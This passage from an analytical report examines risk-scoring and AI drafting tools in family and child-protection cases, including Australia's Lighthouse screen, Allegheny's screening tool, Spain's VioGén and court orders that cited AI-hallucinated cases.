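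The more serious drawback is the loss of privacy. Councils would hold recordings of children, arguments and illness in people's homes, and of visitors unconnected with the case. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* notes that recording can also distress people who associate it with police interviews. Keeping audio only for court cases would better protect privacy, but a worker often can't know within 30 days whether a family will end up in court. A better compromise might be to keep the recording until the family has seen the note and had a chance to dispute it, and for longer if they dispute it or court proceedings begin.

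Showing the family the note would also let the only other people at the visit check it. This would take time, and it could be dangerous if a violent partner read what a mother or child had disclosed, so workers would need to leave out some entries or keep them separate.

Keeping the unedited AI version of a summary in the file would be more useful than marking AI-generated text. Lawyers could then see what the worker had changed, though they would still need the audio to know whether either version was right. Marking would at least help the judge and the lawyers see what to ask about, but marking individual sentences becomes guesswork once a worker has rewritten half of a summary, and a general label on every document would soon be of little use to the judge.

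The easiest safeguard is to have the social worker who wrote a statement confirm it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has recommended that ordinary witnesses declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statement, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). Experts could use AI in this way but would have to declare it. The proposals cover civil cases, so they wouldn't automatically apply in family courts. If family courts copied the rule for ordinary witnesses, a social worker whose statement drew on an AI summary might be unable to sign the declaration honestly. The rule for experts would suit her better because she could use the tool and disclose it, but neither declaration would prove that she had checked the record.

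### Does the saved time go to families?

Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that, with proper review, testing and regulation, transcription tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care.

The largest estimates of time saved come from an evaluation of Magic Notes that the vendor commissioned. Sargeant reports that workers estimated saving 6.8 to 7.2 hours a week on written work, a reduction of 35 to 41%, and about 2.7 hours per assessment. The evaluation had no comparison group. Even if the estimates are right, careful checking could use up much of the time saved. If an assessment draws on three one-hour visits, for example, replaying all the recordings takes three hours, which is more than the 2.7 hours saved.

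The check is still worth doing, and she needn't replay the whole recording. She could listen again to the passages about violence, self-harm or a child's own account, where an error would matter most. She would still miss an important remark that the software had left out altogether, unless she remembered it.

When Hertfordshire police tried an AI tool for writing witness statements, it saved no time on calls or reports, because staff had to correct hallucinations and poorly connected accounts.

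The rest of the time saved can go on meeting managers' higher expectations. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that their managers expected more after AI was introduced, and that assessments had become longer and more detailed. Longer assessments give the judge more to read, but they don't mean that social workers visited the family more often. Councils could check whether families get more of social workers' time by comparing the hours spent with them before and after introducing the tool, but their evaluations have focused on efficiency.

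## Safety screening of parenting cases in Australia

Australia's main family court uses the result of its safety screening tool to help decide how to manage a parenting case, but the judge who decides the case never sees that result. This differs from care cases in which a judge may read an AI-drafted note without knowing that software wrote it.

The court's screening programme, Lighthouse, began as a pilot in Adelaide, Brisbane and Parramatta in December 2020 and expanded to 15 of the court's registries in November 2022. Its screening tool, Family DOORS Triage, is a questionnaire with fixed scoring rules and doesn't learn from past cases. The court could still rely on it too much, because counsellors know the result when they open a file, and parents with a lower result usually get no review.

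### From the questionnaire to the Evatt List

When someone applies for orders about a child, or responds to an application, the court emails a link to the questionnaire. According to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Lighthouse overview*, the questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and consists of yes/no questions that don't ask for details or examples. Answering is voluntary.

The questions cover ten areas, including conflict, mental health, the children's safety and the parent's own safety. An answer that suggests danger leads to further questions about what support the parent needs and what she has done to stay safe. The court then applies its scoring rules and classes the parent as high, medium or low risk. The rules give extra weight to how the parent is coping, the children's safety, the parent's safety and whether the parent is behaving safely.

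If the screening result is high risk, a triage counsellor reviews the file and may interview the parent by phone. Triage counsellors are court employees with a background in a field such as social work. The counsellor can refer the case to a judicial registrar, an official with some of a judge's powers, who decides whether it belongs on the Evatt List. This list is for families at high risk and has specially trained judges and registrars who gather information early. Parents classed as medium or low risk get online safety planning and details of support services, and their cases normally follow the standard path.

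In an example the court gives, the parent who started the case didn't complete the screen. The other parent's lawyer phoned for help, and the next day that parent answered the questions by phone with an interpreter, reporting controlling violence and isolation. The registrar put the case on the Evatt List, appointed a lawyer for the six-year-old child and ordered agencies to share information. Child welfare records then showed a risk that someone could be killed. The court chose this case to illustrate the programme, so it doesn't show how often Lighthouse works this well.

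### A flag on three parents in five

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Lighthouse update* (2024) reports that more than 17,000 parties completed the screen in the two years after the expansion, and that 61% of them were initially rated high risk. Over the same period, counsellors carried out over 12,000 file reviews, and over 3,000 cases went on to the Evatt List. In *Senate Estimates*, the court's chief executive, Pringle (2026), again put the high-risk share at 61% but gave the parliamentary committee no newer totals.

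The label applies to 61% of parents, so the court can't use it to decide whom to help first. The counsellors have to do most of that sorting, and they review about 115 files a week.

The high rate may reflect the kind of cases that reach the court rather than an oversensitive screen. Pringle says that 86% of the court's parenting cases involve allegations of family violence. Most separating couples never ask a court to decide about their children, and those who do are more likely to report violence. Even so, if nearly every file a counsellor reviews has the same label, and the label is usually right, she may start to confirm it without checking as carefully.

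### Parents and cases are different units

It would be wrong to subtract 3,000 from 12,000 and conclude that reviewers rejected 9,000 warnings. The court counts screens by party and the Evatt List by case, and one case can have two or more screened parties. The share of screened cases on the list depends on how often both parents answered:

| Parents who completed the screen | Cases with a screen | Share on the Evatt List |
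|---|---|---|
| One in every case | 17,000 | 18% |
| Two in half of the cases, one in the rest | about 11,300 | 26% |
| Two in every case | 8,500 | 35% |

Under any of these assumptions, many cases with a high-risk parent never reach the list. The counsellor may have lowered the risk level, the registrar may have thought the standard path was enough, or the parents may have settled first. The court's totals don't separate these reasons, and only a lowered risk level would mean that a person had disagreed with the screening result.

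The number of reviews is also hard to interpret. Counsellors did 12,000 reviews, but the screen flagged only about 10,400 of the 17,000 parties, so they must have reviewed some parties the screen hadn't flagged or reviewed some files more than once.

### The 2025 validity study

To compare the screen's results with counsellors' decisions, Wells, McIntosh and colleagues (2025), in *Family Violence Risk on Entry to the Family Courts of Australia*, used the records of 4,175 parties. All of them had completed the screen between September 2021 and September 2023 and agreed to share their data. The screen classed 61.8% as high risk, including about 72% of the women and 49% of the men. For 4,171 of the parties, the researchers could also see whether the counsellor had referred the case for the Evatt List:

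| Screen's result | Referred for the Evatt List | Standard path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,037 | 541 | 2,578 |
| Medium | 7 | 697 | 704 |
| Low | 42 | 847 | 889 |
| Total | 2,086 | 2,085 | 4,171 |

Wells and colleagues report that the screen agreed with the later assessment for 87% of parties. In that figure, only the 541 parties whose risk the counsellors lowered count as disagreements. If the 49 whose risk they raised are included, agreement falls to 86%.

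The more serious problem is that both figures count as agreement 1,544 low- and medium-risk parties who stayed on the standard path, even though counsellors didn't review most of them. Among the parties the screen classed as high risk, counsellors confirmed the rating for 79% and downgraded it for 21%.

The downgrades show that counsellors don't approve every warning. But the study can't show how many of the 2,037 confirmations were correct, because the counsellors knew the screen's result and may have given it too much weight. To test for automation bias, the court could give counsellors a mix of high-, medium- and low-risk files with the results hidden, then compare their decisions with those of counsellors who saw them.

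Wells and colleagues also describe the screen as having "missed" only 1.2% of cases. These are the 49 parties whose risk rating counsellors raised, usually because other information had prompted them to check. The true number of misses could be much higher, since counsellors rarely examined the other low- and medium-risk files. Of the 49 known misses, the screen had rated 42 as low risk and seven as medium. One possible reason is that a frightened parent who hides the violence answers "no" throughout and is rated low risk.

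The researchers call the 541 downgrades "false positives" and refer to "exaggerated" claims among some groups, such as non-Indigenous men and people who had been separated for more than two years. This goes further than their evidence, because a downgrade shows only that the counsellor disagreed with the screen, and either could have been wrong. Most of the downgraded parties had reported a high risk to their children in the other parent's care, and a parent can be right about that risk without being afraid for their own safety.

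Although the paper's title includes the words "predictive validity", the study measured only which cases counsellors referred for consideration for the Evatt List. It didn't measure which cases reached the list or whether the screen predicted later violence. Jennifer McIntosh, one of the authors, helped create the screen, and another author works for the court. The team plans to follow families for up to a year after they enter the court, which should provide better evidence.

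The court changed the questionnaire in November 2023, two months after the data in the 2025 paper ends, so the paper's detailed results describe the older version. The court added questions to detect coercive control, a pattern of behaviour that one partner uses to dominate the other, and more questions about risks to children. It says McIntosh's later analysis found the new version still accurate, but it gives no figures.

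### Earlier studies of the DOORS screens

The court's tool is adapted from the Family Law DOORS (Detection of Overall Risk Screen), a longer screen that McIntosh and Claire Ralfs published in 2012 for professionals who work with separating families. The first part of DOORS has 109 yes/no questions. Practitioners then discuss any warning signs with the client and assess the risk in detail if necessary.

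Researchers first tested that version on more than 600 cases in 2016, and again on a larger group in 2018. Both studies compared people's answers with external signs of danger, a stronger test than asking whether a counsellor who has seen the result agrees with it. *The family law detection of overall risk screen (FL‐DOORS)* (Booth, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports 6,089 people across the two samples and describes the screen as fit for purpose.

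These studies support the general approach, but they don't show how accurate the court's version is. The longer screen was used at mediation and counselling services, where clients have less reason to fear that their answers will affect a court case. The court also has its own scoring rules, so the same answers could produce a different risk level.

Booth and colleagues then studied whether repeated screening could track changes in risk. That matters for Lighthouse, which normally screens parents only once, when they enter the court. A former partner may make his first threat three months later, after receiving the other parent's proposals. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia said in a 2022 notice that a judge can't refer a case to the Evatt List, and a parent can't ask to join it later in the proceedings. The judge can still respond to the threat, but only on the standard path.

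### What parents leave out

Family DOORS Triage depends on what parents choose to report, unlike risk scores that agencies compute from official records. Wells and colleagues note that women often understate violence because they fear retaliation. A parent may also answer "no" because her former partner can read her phone, or because she has come to see his behaviour as normal. The court tells people to open the link somewhere safe, but it can't check that they do.

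The developers of the original screen argue that forms make disclosure easier. *The Family Law DOORS*, an article defending the screen on the Australian Institute of Family Studies website, cites an anonymous survey of 141 clients who had just completed the screen. About 68% found it easier to disclose sensitive information on a form than face to face, and nearly 96% said they had been completely honest. The 68% figure is useful, but the 96% figure is weak evidence because a client who has just hidden violence on one form may not admit it on the next.

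The screen's overall result also seems to depend heavily on parties' answers about their own safety. In the 2025 study, 58.7% of parties were at high risk in that area, close to the 61.8% who got a high result overall. No other area had a rate above 14.3%. A parent who isn't afraid, or won't admit it, is therefore much less likely to receive a review. This could be a particular problem when the main danger is to the child.

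Parents can exaggerate too. Their answers can't help them prove anything in court, which removes one reason to exaggerate, but a high result may bring earlier attention and more support. Yes/no questions make exaggeration harder to detect because the parent doesn't have to describe what happened. The counsellor's interview can help because it allows her to ask for details, such as when the last threat was and what the other parent said.

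Nobody completes the screen in 22% of eligible cases, and these cases can't go on the Evatt List because at least one party must have completed it. Lighthouse also doesn't cover the regional towns that judges visit on circuit, although Pringle says family violence is more common in regional and rural areas.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The court has good reason to accept many false alarms, because a missed case can leave a child in danger and most missed cases never reach a counsellor. A false alarm usually takes up some of a counsellor's time, and she can correct it before the case reaches the Evatt List.

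A simple calculation shows how many. Let *p* be the chance that a parent's case is dangerous, *F* the cost of an unnecessary review and *M* the cost of a missed case. A review is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review, counsellors should review every parent whose chance of being in danger exceeds about 5%. In the 2025 study, counsellors confirmed almost four warnings for each one they downgraded. By this standard, the court could justifiably flag more parents.

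The calculation assumes that each extra review adds the same burden, however many the counsellors already have to do. But a longer queue could delay help for the parents in most danger or leave less time for each file. The *Review of the operation of the Federal Circuit and Family Court* (2025) also records complaints that the required first steps sometimes delay cases that need a specialist list or an urgent hearing.

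Reviewing a random sample of lower-risk files would show whether the court should flag more people. If counsellors had reviewed 200 randomly chosen parties from the study's 1,593 low- and medium-risk parties, their workload would have grown by about 8%. If they had found no dangerous cases, the formula used for AVA's test questions would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.5%. If they had found a few, the court would have learned what kinds of answers to look at again.

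### Keeping the result from the judge

Australian law makes a parent's screening answers, the risk level and any resulting referrals inadmissible as evidence. The other parent, the lawyers and the judge have no access to the answers. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia tells lawyers not to make submissions about the screen and tells parents not to mention it in their sworn statements. Staff can disclose information in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious and imminent risk of harm.

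This secrecy is meant to encourage honest answers. A mother can report that she is afraid without worrying that her former partner's lawyer will question her about her answer. Wells and colleagues warn against applying their findings to courts where the answers are admissible, because people there may answer differently.

Keeping the risk rating from the judge also protects her from anchoring. If she saw "high risk" before she read the evidence, she might interpret an ambiguous text message as a threat, even though the rating came from one parent's untested answers.

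The protection is incomplete because the registrar makes a formal order when a case goes on the Evatt List and, under the court's published guidance, a case must be assessed as high risk to go on it. A judge hearing an Evatt case therefore knows that somebody considered the family at high risk, but not what either parent answered. She learns much less when a case is on the standard path, because the screen may have found little danger or neither parent may have completed it. She would be wrong to treat the absence of an Evatt order as a sign that the child is safe.

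Secrecy prevents anyone from challenging the result in court. A father can't dispute the answers that helped put his case on the Evatt List. That seems acceptable because the list affects how the court manages the case, and any finding of violence must still rest on evidence he can see and contest. A mother wrongly screened as low risk may lose more. She can give evidence of the violence, but according to the court's *Lighthouse information sheet for practitioners*, no order or request can put her case on the list.

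Outside scrutiny matters more because no one can challenge the screening in individual cases. Yet neither the questionnaire nor the court-commissioned evaluation of the pilot has been published, and other researchers can't freely obtain the data behind the 2025 study. The court could publish how often counsellors and registrars depart from each risk level without revealing any parent's answers.

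## Risk scores in child protection and partner violence

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has let outside researchers compare the risk scores from its Allegheny Family Screening Tool with the decisions staff then made. The tool is therefore one of the few in family cases with evidence on whether people follow incorrect scores. It calculates risk from government records, so unlike the Australian court's questionnaire, it doesn't depend on what a frightened parent is willing to report. Spain's VioGén, which estimates whether a violent partner will attack again, covers far more cases but has much less evidence of this kind.

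### How the Allegheny score works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse as the state defines it. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The tool affects only these discretionary reports. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the county investigated 44% of discretionary reports between 2010 and 2019.

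The screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. It draws on records about everyone named in the report, including earlier contact with child protection, the courts and the jail, as well as the child's birth record. Race isn't an input. The tool scores each child from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. Some results also come with a default decision:

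| Result | What the screener sees | Default | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate | A supervisor must approve |
| Score below 11, with no child under 12 | A low-risk notice without a number | Don't investigate | No special approval |
| Anything else | The number | None | Not applicable |

The county has changed the cut-offs over time. Adding an investigation is easier than cancelling one. This makes sense if missing a child at risk is the worse error, but it gives a screener who doubts a high score more work than one who accepts it.

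Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in current use and says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". More exactly, the score predicts whether the child will enter foster care, as Allegheny County (2019) explained earlier. Officials and a court decide that, and their decision may not reflect whether the child is harmed. If a child is harmed at home and nobody finds out, a low score will look correct in the records. A family that the agency watches closely may also be more likely to have a child removed than an equally dangerous family it doesn't know.

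According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, investigators and caseworkers don't see the score, so it shouldn't reach a judge through their evidence. But it can still affect which cases reach court. If the county visits a home because of a high score and finds a neglected child, the judge will hear about the neglect and can test that evidence without knowing why the county chose to visit. If a low score contributes to a decision not to visit, there may be no case for a judge to hear.

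### When a fault made the scores wrong

For more than a year after the tool's launch in August 2016, a technical fault gave it some wrong inputs. Database searches returned zero for facts in the county's records, such as a family's past contact with child protection. The fault created a nearly ideal test for automation bias, because screeners could still open the correct records themselves and find the error.

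De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the risk scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which staff had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Staff paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Among cases whose correct score called for the high-risk default, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

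Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Among the families they visited in this range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and only 15% of the others.

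The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. Outside the top range, staff investigated these cases about as often as cases where the same displayed score was correct. Even in the top range, they investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. Some of these visits were probably justified, since the allegation may have been serious and the correct score may have been only slightly below the cut-off. To measure how much the flag contributed to unnecessary visits, De-Arteaga and colleagues would have needed to know what staff would have done in the same cases without it.

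The screeners had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A new screener who has always started with a score may have had less practice at noticing when the records contradict it.

### Racial disparity with and without workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' actual decisions in Allegheny with a hypothetical policy that removed their discretion and required the county to investigate every report scoring 15 or more. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

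The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations with it:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, after August 2016 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
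| Workers with the tool, after August 2016 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, from January 2015 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding still held. More families of both races would be investigated under the hypothetical policy, but this explains only part of the difference. With the tool alone, Black children would have been investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when workers used the tool.

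The last row of the table shows that the gap was about the same before the tool arrived, so these figures mostly show that workers kept the tool from widening it. The county also never planned to adopt the imaginary policy, since it says the tool exists to support professional judgment.

Correcting the data also reversed the comparison between the tool and the workers. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but the corrected figures are 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues now say that nobody can tell from these analyses which is more accurate. The measure was also weak, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or somebody soon reported the family again, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both outcomes.

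Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. These workers considered the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. Their decisions about Black children differed from the tool's in both directions. In the original data, they decided against investigating 22.3% of all the Black children in the sample when the tool would have recommended it, and they investigated about 13% when it would not have.

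One group may face more danger than another, so a smaller gap isn't automatically a better result. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore measured both the overall gap and the gap among families with similar scores. They compared 79,725 discretionary reports from before and after the launch and estimated that the tool had reduced the overall gap of about 11 points by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, it reduced the gap by 3.1 points. The gap in how often children left home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points.

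This is better evidence on the tool as the county uses it than a comparison with a hypothetical policy. It still depends on the assumption that nothing else changed the gap when the county began using the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked earlier trends and found no sign of such a change, but two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence on a child protection score comes from a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which used a similar tool from the same developers. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran the trial from November 2020 to March 2022. The results here come from the version dated February 2026.

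In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in about half of the families, chosen at random, and saw no score for the rest. No score triggered a default decision, and the teams were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

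Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers hadn't used. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and drug exposure, into one index. This tests the score better than checking whether it predicted foster care, because a hospital visit doesn't depend on the agency's own decision to remove a child.

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of making it available | *p*-value |
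|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 by definition | down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | down 3.4, or 21% | 0.068 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 children | 1.2 | down 0.2, or 16% | 0.585 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for the whole index is barely significant and the injury result is not significant. The maltreatment result is nearly uninformative because such diagnoses are so rare. All six kinds of visit became less common, which makes a real benefit more likely, but another trial would be valuable.

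When the teams could see the scores, they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often, and the total number of investigations stayed the same, but they chose different children at each level of risk. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, up from 6% when it hadn't. The children the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer of the hospital visits in the index afterwards, although that result was only marginally significant.

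One plausible reason is that the score summarised the family's history, leaving the team more time for the new allegation, which the tool didn't use. When the score was available, team notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The workers knew what the tool left out, so they had a clear reason to keep looking. A tool that claimed to consider everything might not have had this effect.

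The trial can't show that workers with a score do better than the score alone, because Colorado law didn't allow a group in which the tool decided. Grimon and Mills instead simulated such a group, in which the tool selects the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. Even on assumptions that favour the tool, children did slightly better with the teams, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The paper's claim that people and the tool together would beat automation is plausible but unproven.

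The findings on race are weaker still. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the score, and about as often when they did. But only 170 Black children took part, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant fall in health disparities between groups. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and they say in the latest version that the fall could be due to chance.

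### VioGén and Spanish protection orders

Police in Spain use VioGén when somebody reports violence by a partner or former partner. They fill in a standard form, the police risk assessment (VPR), largely from the victim's answers. The system uses the form to rate the risk that the same person will attack her again, and this rating affects how much police protection she receives. Police update the assessment with a second form, the VPER, as the case develops. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reports about 60,000 active cases at any time.

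The risk level can only be as accurate as the answers used to calculate it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) warns that ambiguous or badly timed questions could make the prediction inaccurate. A frightened woman may also leave out a threat, as a parent might on the Australian court's questionnaire. Her risk level would then be wrong even though it was calculated correctly from her answers.

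Officers may raise the risk level to guard against this. That is the right direction for a safety check, since a level that is too low can leave a victim without protection. But it works only if the officer knows something the form missed, or is willing to trust her own impression of the victim over the system's result.

The judge may also see the risk level in the police file. Under Spanish law, a protection order can ban a man from approaching the victim and temporarily settle family matters, such as who stays in the home and where the children live. A judge who reads "low risk" before hearing the victim may be slower to believe that she is in danger. In Australia, the family court avoids this anchoring by keeping the screening result from the judge. Hiding the risk level would do more harm in Spain, where the judge may need the police's view urgently. The file would be more useful if it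 also showed the answers behind the level and whether an officer had changed it.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can show

Spanish officers are widely reported to accept VioGén's risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers should nearly always accept the level if it is nearly always right, so even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that they simply defer to the machine, though people often cite it as a sign that they do.

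In each column of the invented example below, officers review 1,000 assessments and change 50 of them. The example assumes that someone could later establish the correct risk level for each case.

| | Accurate tool | Poor tool, careless officers | Poor tool, missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong levels from the tool | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong levels that other available information could expose | 40 | 150 | 45 |
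| Wrong levels that officers correct | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Right levels that officers spoil | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong levels after review | 20 | 170 | 170 |

Only the careless officers show much automation bias. They miss 110 errors they could have caught, compared with five in each of the other columns. Where officers lack the facts, the result is just as bad for victims, but telling them to be more sceptical would hardly help. The police would need better questions or more information.

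With the symbols used earlier for the value of review, the acceptance rate is

*a* = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *w* is the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. Knowing *a* gives one equation with three unknowns, so many different combinations fit the same 95%.

The rules for changing a risk level also affect how often officers change it. If officers can raise a level but not lower it, an officer who thinks it is too high will appear to have accepted it. Officers may also act on their judgment while filling in the form. One who believes the victim is in serious danger might choose the higher-risk answer to a question when in doubt, and then have no reason to change the resulting level.

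A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. In Colorado, the teams' choices hardly followed the score, but the children seem to have benefited from it. In Allegheny, the rate itself is uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool flagged on screen, or 29% of those it should have flagged. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21%, but they counted children over a longer period and used the data that the county later corrected.

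The Spanish police could test whether officers rely too much on VioGén by asking them to record their own risk estimate before they see the system's. If an officer writes "high", sees "low" and accepts it without noting a new reason, that suggests deference, but not necessarily a mistake, because the system may have been right. The police would need to repeat this across many cases and compare the results with later violence.

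Later violence is an imperfect measure of a risk score's accuracy because protection is supposed to prevent it. If officers raise a woman's risk level and a patrol then keeps her former partner away, the higher level will look like a false alarm. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing victims who had the same risk level and similar protection, and by counting threats and breaches of court orders as well as assaults.

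The most direct test would deliberately repeat what happened by accident in Allegheny. Instructors could give officers realistic training files, some with a wrong risk level and evidence of the error, and measure how many they correct. Other files should have correct levels, to measure how often officers change a correct level to a wrong one. The test would put no victim at risk, but officers might check more carefully in training than at the end of a night shift.

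Spain revised VioGén in 2025, so the rate at which officers accepted the older version's risk scores may no longer apply. If the police recorded officers' own risk estimates under the new version, they could see whether any change in that rate came from better predictions or from a change in how much officers trust them.

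## A Georgia divorce order that cited invented cases, and AI drafting for judges

A draft order becomes the court's decision as soon as the judge signs it, whereas a risk score is at most one item in the file the judge reads. In a Georgia divorce, a judge signed an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The order seems to have come from the husband's lawyer, and nobody has shown that the judge used AI herself. Some courts now give judges software that drafts rulings, so those judges also have to check text they didn't write.

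### What happened in Shahid v. Esaam

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, describes the history of the case. Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam separated in July 2021. Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife only by publication, which normally means a notice in a newspaper. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas and that Esaam hadn't made a reasonable effort to find her, which the law requires before a spouse can rely on a published notice.

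Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, replied with citations to seven cases, none of which seem to exist. After a hearing, Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith issued a three-page order in May 2024 refusing to reopen the divorce, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judges slam Atlanta divorce lawyer’s apparent use of AI* (2025). The order cited two of the seven cases.

Shahid pointed this out when she appealed. Lynch ignored the point in her brief and cited 15 cases, seven of them fictitious and four real but irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees under a state statute, even though the same court had said more than 30 years earlier that the statute doesn't cover appeals.

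On 30 June 2025 Georgia's appeal court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch the maximum of $2,500, payable to Shahid. It made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order, because it corrects legal errors and can't settle disputed facts. It thought the filings looked like the work of generative AI but said it could "only speculate" about the brief. Lynch didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

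One of the court's reasons for suspecting AI is weak. Watkins considered the share of bad citations in the brief, 73%, consistent with a general-purpose language model, because Stanford researchers had found that such models hallucinate at least 75% of the time. But the Stanford figure measures how often older models erred on questions about a court's core ruling, not the share of bad citations in a brief. The invented case names and page numbers are better evidence because language models often produce them, but they aren't proof.

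Shahid might well have lost her appeal if the order had reached the same result with real citations. She had no transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. Watkins held that the non-existent cases rebutted this presumption. The appeal court did not decide whether Esaam had searched hard enough for his wife.

### Signing an order that the winning side wrote

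Judges in many American state courts commonly have lawyers draft their orders, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post about the case on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Typically, the judge decides who wins, asks that side's lawyer to write the order, then reads the draft and signs it. This saves a lot of time for a judge with few staff, and the lawyer already knows the case. But the lawyer wants the order to survive an appeal, so she has little reason to include the other side's best argument.

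If the judge has already decided, the draft is unlikely to change the result, but it still supplies the reasons. Watkins says the order "purports to have been prepared" by Lynch, but he doesn't record whether Parker-Smith had decided before she saw the draft, or whether Shahid's side could comment on it before she signed.

| Stage | Who could have caught the fake cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
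| Reply to Shahid's request | Lynch, before filing | She cited seven cases that don't seem to exist |
| Hearing | Shahid's side and the judge | The opinion records no challenge to the cases |
| Order | The judge, before signing | She signed it with two of the fake cases in it |
| Application to appeal | Shahid's side | They pointed out both cases |
| Brief for the appeal | Lynch, after this warning | She cited 11 more fictitious or irrelevant cases |
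| Appeal | Three appeal judges | They confirmed that the two cases don't exist and listed the other bad citations |

It is doubtful whether the trial judge's mistake was automation bias. She may have thought she was accepting the work of a lawyer, who has a duty not to mislead the court. Before language models, few judges would have expected a lawyer to invent a case. Trusting a lawyer's citations is now riskier, because a lawyer can pass on a fake case without knowing it.

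The other side's check did catch the invented cases, but Shahid needed permission to appeal, which she got in July 2024, according to *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2024). The court then took almost a year to cancel the order. Someone who couldn't afford an appeal would have remained bound by it.

The blog post said its author had never before seen a court report that a judge had cited a case AI had probably invented. It has happened again since. In March 2026, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 in a dispute over custody of a dog, after a San Diego court commissioner approved an order with fake citations. The court also warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*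 (Elletson, 2026) reports that in June a Georgia appeal court overturned an order in a group of race discrimination suits and said the order contained at least one hallucinated case. These examples can't show how common the problem is, because they include only the orders in which somebody noticed it.

### Two federal judges who withdrew their orders

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew faulty orders in cases outside family law after their staff had used AI. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. Neals wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the decision without permission and without telling anyone. On 22 July, a lawyer for CorMedix sent the court a list of errors, including misstated outcomes of earlier cases and invented quotations. Neals withdrew the decision the next day,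 according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

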